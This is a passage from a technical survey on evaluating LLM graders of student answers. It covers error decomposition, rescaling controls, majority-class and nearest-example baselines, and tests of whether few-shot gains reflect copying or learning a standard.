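
A standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from their average. The correlation is Pearson's, which uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks. *Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (2026), a paper on models that predict numbers, includes a short proof in which the gap between the two averages separates out as the first term, and the other two terms make up the variance of what is left.

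The first term is large when a grader is too harsh or too lenient, and the second is large when it spreads its scores too widely or too narrowly. Only the third depends on which answer gets which score. But the third term also contains the grader's standard deviation, so a grader can shrink it by bunching its scores, without ordering the answers any better. For a positive correlation, the standard deviation that minimizes the squared error is the human standard deviation multiplied by the correlation. A grader whose correlation with humans is 0.3 therefore has the lowest squared error when its standard deviation is 0.3 times the human one. At a correlation of zero, it has the lowest squared error when it gives every answer the same score.

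*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) reports realistic numbers from an experiment on physics essays at Durham University. Human marks averaged 66.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 6.1. AI graders working without guidance averaged 52.4, with a standard deviation of 11.0. With marking guidance and five graded scripts in the prompt, they averaged 64.0, with a standard deviation of 4.3. The table shows what the squared error would be if these graders could not rank the scripts at all, giving a correlation of zero.

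| Grader | Means | Standard deviations | Third term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 13.9² = 193.2 | 4.9² = 24.0 | 2 × 11.0 × 6.1 = 134.2 | 351.4 |
| Five graded scripts | 2.3² = 5.3 | 1.8² = 3.2 | 2 × 4.3 × 6.1 = 52.5 | 61.0 |
| Always answers 66.3 | 0 | 6.1² = 37.2 | 0 | 37.2 |

The error falls by more than 80% even though the grader's scores don't distinguish good scripts from bad ones. A program that gives every script 66.3 has an even lower error. To match that program, the graders given five graded scripts would need a correlation of about 0.45.

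This is only an illustration, because the figures pool the marks of five models and of individual human markers. The study measured errors against the average human mark for each script, which varies less than individual marks do.

### The Durham essays

Five experienced markers graded 60 scripts, some by students and some by AI. Each script contained five essays of about 300 words on topics such as the interpretation of quantum mechanics. Yeadon and colleagues then set aside five scripts as demonstrations, which they call anchors, at the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of the average human marks. Five models marked the remaining 55 scripts under three conditions: blind, with the guidance the human markers had used, and with both the guidance and the anchors.

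The few-shot gain is the difference between the last two conditions, since both prompts included the guidance. Guidance alone reduced the mean absolute error of the five models' averaged marks only slightly, from 13.4 marks in the blind condition to 12.9. GPT-5.2 and Claude improved with guidance, while DeepSeek and Grok got worse. Adding the anchors cut the error of the averaged marks to 3.2.

The table gives each grader's mean absolute error in marks, followed by its Spearman correlation with the average human mark and the 95% confidence interval.

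| Grader | Error, blind | Error, anchors | Correlation, blind | Correlation, guidance | Correlation, anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.0 | 4.2 | 0.11 (−0.15 to 0.35) | 0.01 (−0.25 to 0.26) | −0.02 (−0.27 to 0.23) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 | 0.15 (−0.10 to 0.39) | 0.05 (−0.21 to 0.30) | −0.02 (−0.27 to 0.24) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.1 | 3.4 | −0.01 (−0.27 to 0.25) | −0.10 (−0.35 to 0.16) | 0.11 (−0.15 to 0.36) |
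| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.9 | 3.0 | 0.09 (−0.17 to 0.34) | −0.05 (−0.30 to 0.21) | 0.02 (−0.25 to 0.28) |
| Grok 4.1 | 9.6 | 3.9 | 0.09 (−0.17 to 0.34) | −0.02 (−0.28 to 0.23) | 0.03 (−0.22 to 0.28) |
| Average of the five | 13.4 | 3.2 | 0.09 (−0.17 to 0.34) | −0.04 (−0.29 to 0.21) | 0.03 (−0.22 to 0.28) |

Every model's error fell steeply, but every interval for the correlation includes zero. Two human markers differed by 6.84 marks on average, so the anchored graders came closer to the average human mark than the markers came to each other. Yeadon and colleagues conclude that the anchors pulled the models' marks toward the middle of the human range, so the lower errors alone don't show that the models had become better markers than the physicists.

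The prompt makes this explanation more likely. The anchors had human marks of 12.2, 13.0, 13.4, 13.6 and 14.2 out of 20, equivalent to 61 to 71 out of 100, so the models could see how narrow the human range was. Always answering 67 would miss these five marks by an average of 2.6 points, less than any model's error on the test scripts. The prompt also included an instruction to use the anchors only to calibrate what low, middle and high marks look like, so the experiment is weaker evidence about demonstrations that come without such an instruction.

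### The ceiling set by human disagreement

The main limit of the Durham experiment is that the human markers barely agreed about which scripts were better. The average rank correlation between two markers was 0.054, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.31, so there was little shared ranking for a grader to learn from demonstrations or anything else.

A standard result in the theory of testing gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose each marker's score is the script's true quality plus an independent error, and any two markers correlate at r. A perfect grader, which knows the true quality, would then correlate with a single marker at only √r. Its correlation with the average of k markers would be

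√(kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r))

With r = 0.054 and five markers, a perfect grader's expected correlation is about 0.47. With 55 scripts, a correlation has to exceed about 0.27 before its confidence interval excludes zero. The experiment would therefore probably have detected a perfect grader, but it could easily have missed one that was half as good. It shows that demonstrations can greatly reduce error without visibly improving the ordering, but not that they can't teach an essay standard, because these markers hardly shared one.

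Even without the anchors, DeepSeek ranked the scripts fairly consistently. Its rankings from repeated runs correlated with each other at 0.82 to 0.85, but the human markers didn't share that order. The same five models ranked answers to university physics questions much more as humans did, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.69 and no demonstrations. Even a deliberately false model solution left most of that ranking intact, though it greatly raised the models' error on shorter questions.

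### A better correlation can also come from the scale

A grader's rank correlation can improve even if the grader has not become better at judging quality. Suppose the teacher marks two classes, and one usually earns higher marks than the other. A grader that learns only this will order the pooled answers better, but it will order the pupils within each class as poorly as before.

*LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in a related task. Test developers want questions that separate stronger students from weaker ones, which they measure as the correlation between answering a question correctly and the total test score. The researchers asked models to predict this correlation for 793 reading questions from Cambridge English tests at four levels of difficulty. The models judged questions rather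 than grading answers, but demonstrations could help them in the same ways.

Each four-shot prompt included questions from the same level as the test question but from different reading passages. The table compares the results with and without these questions. The error is the root mean squared error, and each few-shot figure is an average over three sets of demonstrations.

| Model | Overall correlation, zero- to four-shot | Correlation within levels, zero- to four-shot | Error, zero- to four-shot |
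|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.129 to 0.263 | 0.103 to 0.038 | 0.154 to 0.141 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.140 to 0.176 | 0.053 to −0.012 | 0.193 to 0.144 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.043 to 0.231 | 0.025 to 0.010 | 0.211 to 0.140 |

The overall correlation and the error improved in all nine runs, but no model became better on average at ordering questions within a level. The demonstrations showed the level's typical value, which fell from 0.414 at the easiest level to 0.239 at the hardest. A program that predicts only each level's average, calculated from other passages, reaches an overall correlation of 0.266, almost the same as GPT-5.5 with four demonstrations. Always answering the overall average gives an error of 0.133, lower than any few-shot result, although that average is calculated from the values the models had to predict. Eight demonstrations didn't reliably improve the ordering within levels either.

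Many tests of graders also mix several questions, topics or levels, so a rank correlation over the whole set can hide the same effect. Calculating the correlation separately for each question and then averaging the results removes this effect.

Demonstrations sometimes improve ordering, but the evidence is mixed. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles for Research Quality and Do Averaging and Few-shot Help?* (2025) found weak evidence that they improved correlations more often than not. Demonstrations also made a model's scores for the same article vary more from run to run. The study suggests that this variation could make an average over several runs more informative, in which case adding noise to the prompt might also help. In *CLIN* (2026), where models judged the creativity of short Persian literary texts, demonstrations generally lowered correlations with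 human scores in a pilot. GPT-4.1 did best of the few-shot models, but its scores barely changed from zero-shot.

### How much of the disagreement is severity

Demonstrations can reduce error this much only if zero-shot graders use the scale badly to begin with. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models grade 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human marks and the most severe 189 points below, a spread of 219 points. All twelve had similar Pearson correlations with the human marks, from 0.47 to 0.56, so the differences in severity did not show in the correlations. On four sets of English essays, the models' spread was 15% to 33% of the score range, while two trained human markers differed by about 1%.

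Sunkavalli then tested how many human-graded essays it takes to correct a model's severity. Each model graded these anchor essays as usual, without any of them in the prompt, and its other scores were then shifted by its average difference from the human marks. Without correction, the models' error on essays outside the anchor set averaged 191 points, again as the square root of the mean squared error. It fell to 167 with 10 anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100, so ten essays gave about three quarters of the improvement that a hundred did. A straight-line conversion, which can stretch or shrink the scale as well as shift it, reduced the error to 154 with a hundred anchors. A more flexible method that matched the whole distribution of scores fitted the anchors too closely and reduced the error only to 178.

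The human marks had a standard deviation of about 180 points, so always awarding the average mark would give an error of about 180 points. The uncorrected graders did slightly worse than that on average, even though they ranked the essays moderately well. After correction they did better, but a large error remained that no change of scale could remove.

A correct scale still has practical value. With a pass mark of 600, one of the most severe models wrongly failed 56% of all essays, judged by the human verdict. After correction with a hundred anchors, it wrongly failed 10% but also wrongly passed 16%. For some essay sets, shifting every score by the same amount isn't enough. In two of the four English sets, the models were relatively generous to weak essays and harsh on strong ones. One set showed the reverse, and the other showed no such pattern.

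Changing the prompt can easily shift a grader's scores without changing their order much. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had two open models score solutions to research-level mathematics problems with differently worded prompts. The level of the scores changed, but the rankings from different prompts correlated above 0.9. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), four demonstrations improved nearly every grader, and the study says they brought the graders' score distributions closer to the human ones. If that explains the whole improvement, correcting the scores afterward should work just as well as giving examples.

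### The rescaling control

To check this, researchers can use the same demonstrations to rescale the zero-shot grader's scores:

1. Grade each demonstration with the zero-shot prompt, as if it were a test item.
2. Fit a conversion from those scores to the human scores for the same demonstrations.
3. Apply the conversion to the zero-shot scores for the test items.
4. Compare the converted scores with the few-shot grader's scores for those items.

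Suppose the zero-shot grader gives the teacher's six demonstrations 3, 3, 3, 0, 0 and 0 points, and she gave them 4, 4, 4, 1, 1 and 1. Adding one point converts the grader's scores to hers. Suppose also that the zero-shot grader matches her exactly on 40% of the other answers, that adding a point raises this to 65%, and that putting the demonstrations in the prompt instead raises it to 70%. The few-shot gain is then 30 percentage points, but the change of scale is enough to explain 25 of them. Only the other five could be evidence that the grader has learned something about the answers.

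Rescaling that never puts a higher score below a lower one can't reverse the order of two answers. So if few-shot prompting improves the ordering of answers to a single question, this kind of rescaling can't explain the improvement.

The closest published test to this control favours rescaling. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested six graders on rating chatbot replies and on choosing between two replies. They used 20 to 320 human labels to fit conversions of the graders' judgments, and the converted judgments were consistently more accurate than the raw ones. Putting human-labelled examples in the prompt performed poorly by comparison. Van den Burg and colleagues also found that label conversion did far better than demonstrations on the fluency of news summaries. But in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, rescaling failed to reproduce the gain from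 human-rated demonstrations.

A badly designed conversion can make the few-shot grader look better than it is. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) had 18 open models score 1,000 school essays from 1 to 6. The models gave 97% of essays a 2, 3 or 4, while human markers gave those scores to 85%. The researchers used 100 graded essays to learn where each human score should begin on a model's scale. For the best single model, this lowered quadratic weighted kappa on the remaining essays from 0.575 to 0.538. The model gave only whole-number scores, nearly all 2, 3 or 4, so there were few places to put the boundaries. Averaging three models' scores allows finer distinctions, and the average reached 0.621 after the same conversion.

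Maia Polo and colleagues avoided the problem by using the probability a grader gave each possible rating, or the share of 50 repeated runs that produced it. Two answers that both receive a 3 can then differ, because one may have come close to a 4. With only a few demonstrations, a simple shift is also safer than a conversion with several boundaries.

The conversion should use only the grader's scores. Rangel and Davalos found that essay length alone, converted with the same 100 essays, reached a kappa of 0.688. Adding length to the three models' average raised kappa to 0.758, close to the agreement between two human markers. These results show how strongly the human scores follow length. But a conversion that includes length uses a surface feature of the essays, so it no longer isolates the effect of the scale.

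The control may discard some genuine learning. A strict teacher and a lenient one may look for the same ideas and differ only in how good an answer must be to earn 4 points, and where to set that bar is part of a standard. If demonstrations move the bar to the right place, the grader has learned something about this teacher. However, subtracting one fixed number from every score could achieve the same thing, and it won't help the grader score the clever pupil who puts all four ideas in one line. So it makes sense to report the part of the gain that rescaling reproduces separately, instead of dismissing it.

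### A baseline for categories

For graders that return a verdict instead of a number, the equivalent of always answering 66.3 is to give every item the most common human verdict, which is called the majority-class baseline. In Rangel and Davalos's sample, human markers gave 372 of the 1,000 essays a 3, so always answering 3 would be exactly right 37.2% of the time. The 18 models were exactly right between 36% and 49% of the time. A program that guessed at random, but gave each score as often as the humans did, would be right only about 26% of the time. A grader can therefore raise its accuracy by giving the most common verdict more often, much as it can lower its squared error by bunching its scores.

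Kappa helps because a grader that always gives the same verdict gets a kappa of zero. The weakest of the 18 models had slightly lower accuracy than the majority-class baseline, but its quadratic weighted kappa was 0.268, so its scores contained some information about the essays. Accuracy and kappa are most useful when reported together, along with the share of items that received each verdict before and after the demonstrations were added.

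A fair baseline takes the most common verdict from the demonstrations or from other graded items, not from the test answers. If the demonstrations have one example of each label, they don't show which verdict is most common, so researchers need a separate graded sample.

Rescaling also works for yes-or-no verdicts if the grader supplies a probability of "yes". If people accepted 80% of a representative graded sample, an evaluator can move the zero-shot grader's cut-off until the grader also accepts 80% of that sample. The few-shot grader then has to beat this adjusted version on the test items. Verdicts without probabilities don't allow this comparison because there is no cut-off to move. This is why the counts for Fanar, the Qatari model that judged answers about human rights, couldn't show whether demonstrations had only made it stricter. The probabilities behind its zero-shot verdicts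 could have shown whether a stricter cut-off would have caught as many violations as the few-shot grader did, with the same number of false alarms.

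## Is the grader copying from answers that look alike?

Copying the scores of similar answers can improve how a grader ranks answers, which rescaling can't do. So if a few-shot gain remains after the rescaling control, copying could still explain it.

Older language models readily copied labels from their examples. *Z-ICL* (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022) had GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion) judge whether product reviews were positive or negative, with the test review itself included among the labelled demonstrations. When the label on that demonstration was correct, the models repeated it more than 90% of the time. When it was wrong, GPT-J still repeated it 74% of the time and GPT-NeoX 82%. With ordinary demonstrations, GPT-J classified about 84% of these reviews correctly, so it usually copied the wrong label even for reviews it could have classified correctly.

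A grader can copy from demonstrations that only resemble the test item. Lyu and colleagues found that random labels did little harm when the demonstrations were chosen at random, as in earlier work, but much more harm when the demonstrations were those most similar to the test review. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) describes a related experiment by Bertsch and colleagues, who restricted how far a model could connect the examples in a long prompt with one another. Their results suggested that extra examples help mainly because the model finds some that are similar to the test item. The experiment covered only classification, and the restricted model had access to more examples, which may have biased the comparison.

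### How demonstrations overlap with test answers

Careful researchers keep the test answer out of the prompt, but a lot of overlap remains, most often because the demonstrations answer the same question. SciEntsBank, a collection of about 10,000 answers by pupils to 197 science questions, counts an answer as correct if it paraphrases a reference answer. All the correct answers to a question are therefore paraphrases of each other, as Wang and Ormerod (2024) point out in *Generative Language Models with Retrieval Augmented Generation for Automated Short Answer Scoring*. Each question has about 50 answers, of which about 40% are correct, so removing one correct answer still leaves about 20 paraphrases of it.

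Answers can also look alike because they share an author. A pupil who wrote several of the answers uses the same spelling, sentence length and favourite words in each, and a grader could recognize her style and repeat her usual mark. Answers by the same language model tend to share an opening, a layout and stock phrases. If that model usually scores well, its style alone predicts a high score.

Finally, two people can write almost the same thing independently, especially in one sentence. "The sun heated the water and it turned into gas" and "The water turned into gas because the sun heated it" may come from different pupils, but a grader that has seen a score for one hardly needs to read the other. (Graders with extra training can have a further kind of overlap, if they saw the test essays themselves under other rubrics.)

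### Retrieving similar answers on purpose

*What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (2021) reported that GPT-3 did better with demonstrations similar in meaning to the test item than with random ones, and some designers of graders have since chosen examples this way. The grading system in *Ensemble ToT of LLMs and Its Application to Automatic Grading System* (2025), for example, retrieves graded answers to the same question whenever it has any. The benefit doesn't seem to come from helping models recognize the task, since *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) found that similar examples didn't help with that.

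Zhao, Silva and Poulsen (2025), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Graders*, compared three prompts. The first had no examples, the second had five random graded answers to the same question, and the third had the five graded answers most similar to the answer being graded. They measured similarity by converting each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The Texas dataset has about 2,500 answers on data structures, and SAF has about 4,500 on computer networks. The table shows the root mean squared error on a scale from 0 to 100.

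| Dataset | Grader | No examples | Random | Most similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | GPT-4 | 23.30 | 17.82 | 14.79 |
| Texas | GPT-4o | 20.55 | 14.94 | 11.73 |
| Texas | o1-preview | 20.99 | 15.31 | 13.26 |
| SAF | GPT-4 | 27.46 | 24.09 | 22.85 |
| SAF | GPT-4o | 26.80 | 21.32 | 18.62 |
| SAF | o1-preview | 20.61 | 16.57 | 17.48 |
| SciEntsBank | GPT-4 | 33.58 | 30.85 | 28.47 |
| SciEntsBank | GPT-4o | 31.79 | 27.99 | 25.16 |
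| SciEntsBank | o1-preview | 29.52 | 28.44 | 23.83 |

Similar examples gave the lowest error in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception was o1-preview on SAF, though the researchers ran that model on only a random sample of 200 answers. For GPT-4o, random examples produced 57% to 67% of the improvement that similar ones did.

The random examples can still overlap with the answers being graded. If 40% of the answers to a question are correct, five random ones include at least one correct answer about 92% of the time. The prompt also had no rubric or reference answer, so the examples were the grader's only source for what the instructor accepted. Part of the gain may come simply from seeing a correct answer.

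The examples did more than correct the scale of GPT-4o's scores. On Texas, its Pearson correlation with the human scores rose from 0.64 without examples to 0.80 with random ones and 0.88 with similar ones. If these correlations pool all the questions, some of the rise may come from learning which questions earn high marks, as happened with the Cambridge reading tests. The extra benefit of similar examples is also ambiguous, because they would help both a grader that copies scores and one that uses them to see how the instructor treats a particular mistake. Zhao and colleagues didn't test a program that only copies, which could have helped distinguish these explanations.

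Retrieved examples don't always help. Chu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Short Answer Grading with Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a grader that could retrieve expert-graded answers and background documents. Adding three graded examples to a prompt without the documents raised accuracy in four of nine comparisons and lowered it in five, but each question had only 31 to 47 test answers.

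Wang and Ormerod went further and made copying part of the instructions. Their system retrieves similar graded answers, and its prompt asks the grader to make sure that its judgement "aligns with the most similar answer in the examples provided". This worked well on SciEntsBank, where Claude 3 Haiku sorted 76.5% of new answers to familiar questions into the right one of three categories. Always answering "incorrect" would have scored about 46%. When the researchers removed the question and the reference answer from the prompt, apparently leaving the retrieved examples in place, Haiku still got 72.1% right, so it did nearly as well without being shown what the pupils had been asked.

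For questions outside the example store, the prompt had no examples. Removing the question and reference answer from these prompts lowered accuracy from 73.1% to 46.8%, about what the grader would score by giving every answer the same verdict. Wang and Ormerod also moved some of the test answers into the store to measure how much examples from the same question helped. With a fifth of the test answers in the store, accuracy rose from 73.3% to 76.3% on new questions in familiar subjects, and from 69.1% to 78.8% in unfamiliar subjects.

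Much of the grading in this system happens before the language model reads anything. The researchers trained the embedding separately for each question so that answers in the same category would lie close together, which raised accuracy from 73.9% to 76.5%. This means the search for similar answers already draws on the scores. None of their comparisons shows how accurate the system would be if it simply gave each answer the grade of its nearest stored answer, so we can't tell how much the language model added.

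The gap is far larger on a second dataset, BEETLE, but it is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted 73.6% of answers to familiar questions about electricity into the right one of five categories, but only 22.3% of answers to new questions. Labeling every answer to the new questions "correct" would have scored 42%. A grader given the question and a reference answer should do better than that, so something other than the missing examples probably went wrong.

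### Longer and more varied answers

Copying should become less useful as answers become more varied. *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (Poličar, Curk and colleagues, 2025) tested six models in a bioinformatics course with 119 students at the University of Ljubljana. The standard prompt contained a rubric and up to ten answers graded by teaching assistants. The models marked too strictly when given only the rubric and too generously when given only the examples.

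On simple questions, grading from the examples alone was satisfactory. On hard and open-ended questions, Poličar and colleagues report that performance dropped markedly without the rubric. They suggest that most answers to a simple question resemble one of the graded examples, which then act as a "blueprint", while ten examples can't cover the range of answers to an open question. This hypothesis rests on four hard questions and two open-ended ones. The drop also appeared mainly as overly generous grading, since the models judged a similar share of rubric criteria correctly overall with all three prompts.

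Essays fit the same pattern. In *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models*, Llama 3.3 graded 101 school-leaving exams. Weighted kappa for the final grade was 0.29 without examples and 0.48 with the single most similar exam in the prompt. But a fixed set of one good, one average and one bad exam reached 0.46, so searching for similar exams added almost nothing. With the seven most similar exams, kappa fell to 0.38. Wang and Ormerod doubt that their method suits essays, because essay rubrics assess general qualities, while short-answer scoring depends on meaning.

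Even short answers can look alike and deserve different marks. Chu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading*, developed GUIDE, a method that finds such pairs and puts them in the prompt, with an explanation of why each answer earned its score and not the one above or below. Replacing a plain fixed set of examples with GUIDE's raised GPT-4o-mini's grading accuracy from 69% to 80% on chemistry answers and from 59% to 71% on mathematics teachers' answers about teaching. A grader that copies by overall resemblance can't use these pairs, because both answers in a pair resemble the test answer about equally. The added explanations may account for part of the gain, though.

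Training on similar examples also seems to encourage copying. *Contrast Matters* (2026) found that models trained on prompts full of similar examples copied labels blindly more often than models trained on contrasting examples.

### What overlap did to tests of question answering

Question-answering researchers met this problem before few-shot graders became common. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) examined three benchmarks made up of factual questions. In each benchmark, no test question exactly matched a training question. Annotators then checked 1,000 questions from each test set for paraphrases among training questions with similar answers. They found one for 28% to 34% of the test questions.

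Lewis and colleagues then scored existing systems separately on questions with and without such overlap. They also built a program that finds the most similar training question and returns its answer. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers on Natural Questions, one of the collections.

| System | All questions | Paraphrase in training set | Only the answer in training set | Neither |
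|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder (searches Wikipedia) | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| T5-11B (answers from memory) | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART (answers from memory) | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Nearest training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

The copying program can only produce answers from the training set, yet its overall score matches that of BART, a trained language model. Almost all of BART's correct answers were also in the training set. Fusion-in-Decoder beat the copying program by only about two points on paraphrased questions, and nearly all of its lead came from the other questions. These systems learned from examples in training, not from a prompt, but a test of few-shot graders can use the same comparison.

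### Controls for overlap

The simplest control is to keep related answers together when separating possible demonstrations from test answers. An evaluator can put all of a pupil's work in one group or the other, and can do the same with all the outputs of one language model or all the answers to one question. Answers in the two groups can still resemble each other after any of these splits. Pupils with the same teacher may share phrases, a model may have picked up another model's style, and answers to different questions can share a structure, such as a claim followed by "because".

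Splitting by question also removes legitimate information. Graded answers about rust don't show which ideas the teacher counts in answers about the puddle. If the few-shot gain disappears when the demonstrations come from other questions, the grader may have been copying, or it may have lost the only examples that showed what a right answer contains. Writing the four ideas into the rubric in both conditions removes most of this ambiguity.

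For near-duplicates within a question, an evaluator can set a threshold. With φ(a) for the embedding of answer a, the usual measure is cosine similarity:

sim(a, b) = φ(a) · φ(b) ÷ (‖φ(a)‖ ‖φ(b)‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The evaluator removes every demonstration whose similarity to the test answer is at or above a chosen threshold. In GUIDE, Chu and colleagues counted examples as close when their similarity was at least 0.7, although they used the threshold to find pairs, not to remove them. A threshold means little without the name of the embedding model, because two answers that score 0.7 with one model could score 0.5 or 0.9 with another. Results at several thresholds are more informative than results at one, and it helps to read some of the pairs just below the threshold.

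A similarity threshold mainly misses paraphrases. Lewis and colleagues relied on human readers because they expected automatic searches both to miss duplicates and to flag false ones. In a sample of 100 overlapping pairs, 81 differed by only a word or two, but 5 could be matched only by understanding the questions. In one pair, one question asked which North Sea island was home to both St Aidan and St Cuthbert, and the other described the island by reference to a monastery and a folk-rock band. A threshold also removes pairs that look alike but earned different marks, and these pairs may be the best evidence of the standard in the demonstrations.

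The nearest-example baseline leaves the overlap in place and measures how far copying alone would get. For a test answer x and demonstrations x₁ to xₙ with scores s₁ to sₙ, it predicts

ŝ(x) = s_j, where j is the demonstration with the largest sim(x, x_j)

Automated scoring has long used similar programs. *Is getting the right answer just about choosing the right words?* (2014) used the average score of the eight most similar graded answers as one of its features, and *Generative Grading* (2019) treated a nearest-neighbour program as a strong baseline. Simple similarity can still perform about as well as small language models. In *ASAG2024* (2024), a score based only on an answer's similarity to the reference answer had slightly lower error than Llama3-8b.

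For a fair comparison, the baseline should use exactly the demonstrations in the grader's prompt. It also needs a good similarity measure, because a poor one makes any grader look as if it had learned something. On Natural Questions, the copying program scored 26.7% with a learned measure but only 22.2% with one based on shared words. Even a good baseline can miss some copying. A grader might match answers by length or a stock phrase that the embedding barely captures, or it might blend the scores of several demonstrations.

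An evaluator can also plot accuracy against distance. The distance from a test answer to its closest demonstration is

d(x) = 1 − the largest sim(x, x_j)

After sorting the test answers into bands by this distance, the evaluator calculates zero-shot and few-shot accuracy in each band. Unusual answers are often harder to grade anyway, so a fall in few-shot accuracy with distance proves little without the zero-shot comparison. If the grader is copying, few-shot's advantage over zero-shot should shrink as the distance grows, and may even become negative. If it has learned the standard, much of the advantage should remain among the most distant answers. This would directly test the blueprint hypothesis from the bioinformatics course. The test uses the same similarity measure as the baseline, so it has the same limitations. An answer that paraphrases an example in unusual wording would land in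 a distant band, even though the grader could copy that example's score.

### When few-shot prompting only ties with copying

The teacher has now graded 200 puddle answers, and for each of 100 new answers, software puts the six most similar graded ones into the prompt. The grader scores 60 of the new answers correctly with no examples and 78 with the retrieved examples. The nearest-example baseline, which uses no knowledge of evaporation, also scores 78 correctly, so the 18-point gain doesn't show that the grader learned the teacher's standard.

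The tie shows that copying could have produced the whole gain, but not that it did. To find out more, the teacher can separate the answers for which the baseline is right from those for which it is wrong. Here are two graders that would produce the same total:

| | Baseline right (78 answers) | Baseline wrong (22 answers) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 47 | 13 | 60 |
| Few-shot, grader C | 74 | 4 | 78 |
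| Few-shot, grader D | 61 | 17 | 78 |

With the examples, Grader C got 27 more answers right where the nearest example had the right score but 9 fewer where it had the wrong one, so the examples made it worse on the answers where copying gives the wrong score. Grader D is right about 78% of the time in one group and 77% in the other, so its accuracy doesn't depend on whether the nearest example has the right score. The teacher can make the check more precise by counting how often a grader's wrong score matches the nearest example's score.

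### The case for grading by precedent

Using earlier cases is a legitimate way to grade. Courts rely on them, and a human marker who is unsure about an answer may look for a similar one that a colleague has already marked. Precedent helps similar answers get similar marks, and it can settle cases that the rubric's writer never thought of. In short factual answers, similarity in meaning is often nearly the same thing as correctness. *Similarity-Based Content Scoring* (Bexte, Horbach and Zesch, 2023) describes scoring by similarity as an alternative that performs about as well as ordinary trained scoring models and may need fewer graded answers.

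To follow a precedent well, a grader has to know which similarities matter, and that depends on the standard. "The sun's heat turned the water into gas, which went into the air" contains three of the teacher's ideas. Changing "air" to "ground" leaves only two. A careful marker would notice that the change loses a point, but a program that compares overall resemblance would treat the two sentences as nearly identical. A grader that picks out the relevant similarity is applying the standard through its examples. The objection is to copying by resemblance alone, and the most direct way to detect that is to test the grader on pairs of answers that look alike but deserve different scores.

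Even copying by resemblance may be good enough if future answers are like the ones in the pool, and the teacher can check whether they are by comparing distances. In this made-up example, next year's pupils have learned about evaporation from a different textbook:

| Distance to closest example | Few-shot accuracy | Share of test answers | Share of next year's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90% | 60% | 20% |
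| Medium | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| Large | 50% | 10% | 50% |

Accuracy on the test answers is 0.6 × 90 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.1 × 50 = 80%. If accuracy in each band stays the same, overall accuracy next year will be 0.2 × 90 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.5 × 50 = 64%. The teacher can calculate the distances before anyone has graded the new answers, and mark the most distant ones herself or add some to the pool.

The distances won't show her when the standard has changed, though. If she adopts her stricter rule about the sun's heat, next year's answers may be as close to the old examples as before, but many of the scores that the grader copies will be wrong.

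## Does the gain carry over to a standard the examples did not show?

To find out how well a grader applies a changed standard, the teacher has to test it on a held-out standard, meaning one that was not used to score the demonstrations or training items.

Most experiments of this kind used fine-tuned graders. The designs also suit prompted graders, but the numerical results may not carry over. The partial-exposure experiments showed that the same kind of network can generalize differently from examples it was trained on than from examples in its prompt.

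### From new answers to new rubrics

Dzikovska, Nielsen and colleagues (2013), in *SemEval-2013 Task 7*, report on a competition in grading pupils' answers that used the SciEntsBank and BEETLE collections. As Wang and Ormerod explain, it had three kinds of test set. The first contained new answers to questions from the training data. The second contained all the answers to questions that the organizers had kept out of training, on subjects that the training data covered. The third contained answers from subjects missing from the training data, which was possible because SciEntsBank covers 15 areas of science.

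All three keep the same general standard, which is roughly whether the answer agrees with a reference answer. The teacher can go further by regrading her puddle answers under a second rubric, which gives one point for each observation a pupil offers as evidence, such as wet footprints disappearing faster in the sun than in the shade.

| New at test time | Example | What a grader can still reuse |
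|---|---|---|
| Answers | More answers about the puddle | The ideas that count, the wording of good answers, the usual score |
| Questions | Answers about washing drying on a line | The subject's vocabulary, the teacher's strictness |
| Subject areas | Answers about electric circuits | The teacher's strictness, the general look of her good answers |
| Rubric | The puddle answers, regraded for evidence | The score scale, a sense of which answers are good overall |

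Success on new answers shows only that the grader hasn't memorized individual scores. New questions are harder because the grader has no known right answers to match paraphrases against, and must use the question and reference answer to work out what deserves credit. Zesch, Levy and colleagues (2013) studied this difference in *UKP-BIU*, one of the competition entries, by comparing features tied to particular words with features that aren't. For example, "contains the word 'evaporation'" is useless for a question about circuits, while "shares many words with the reference answer" applies to any question.

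Success in a new subject area shows that the grader doesn't depend on the subject's vocabulary either. But a grader could pass all three tests with one fixed idea of good science marking, such as the one it had before seeing the examples. Only a new rubric requires it to score the same answer differently.

### New questions and new writers

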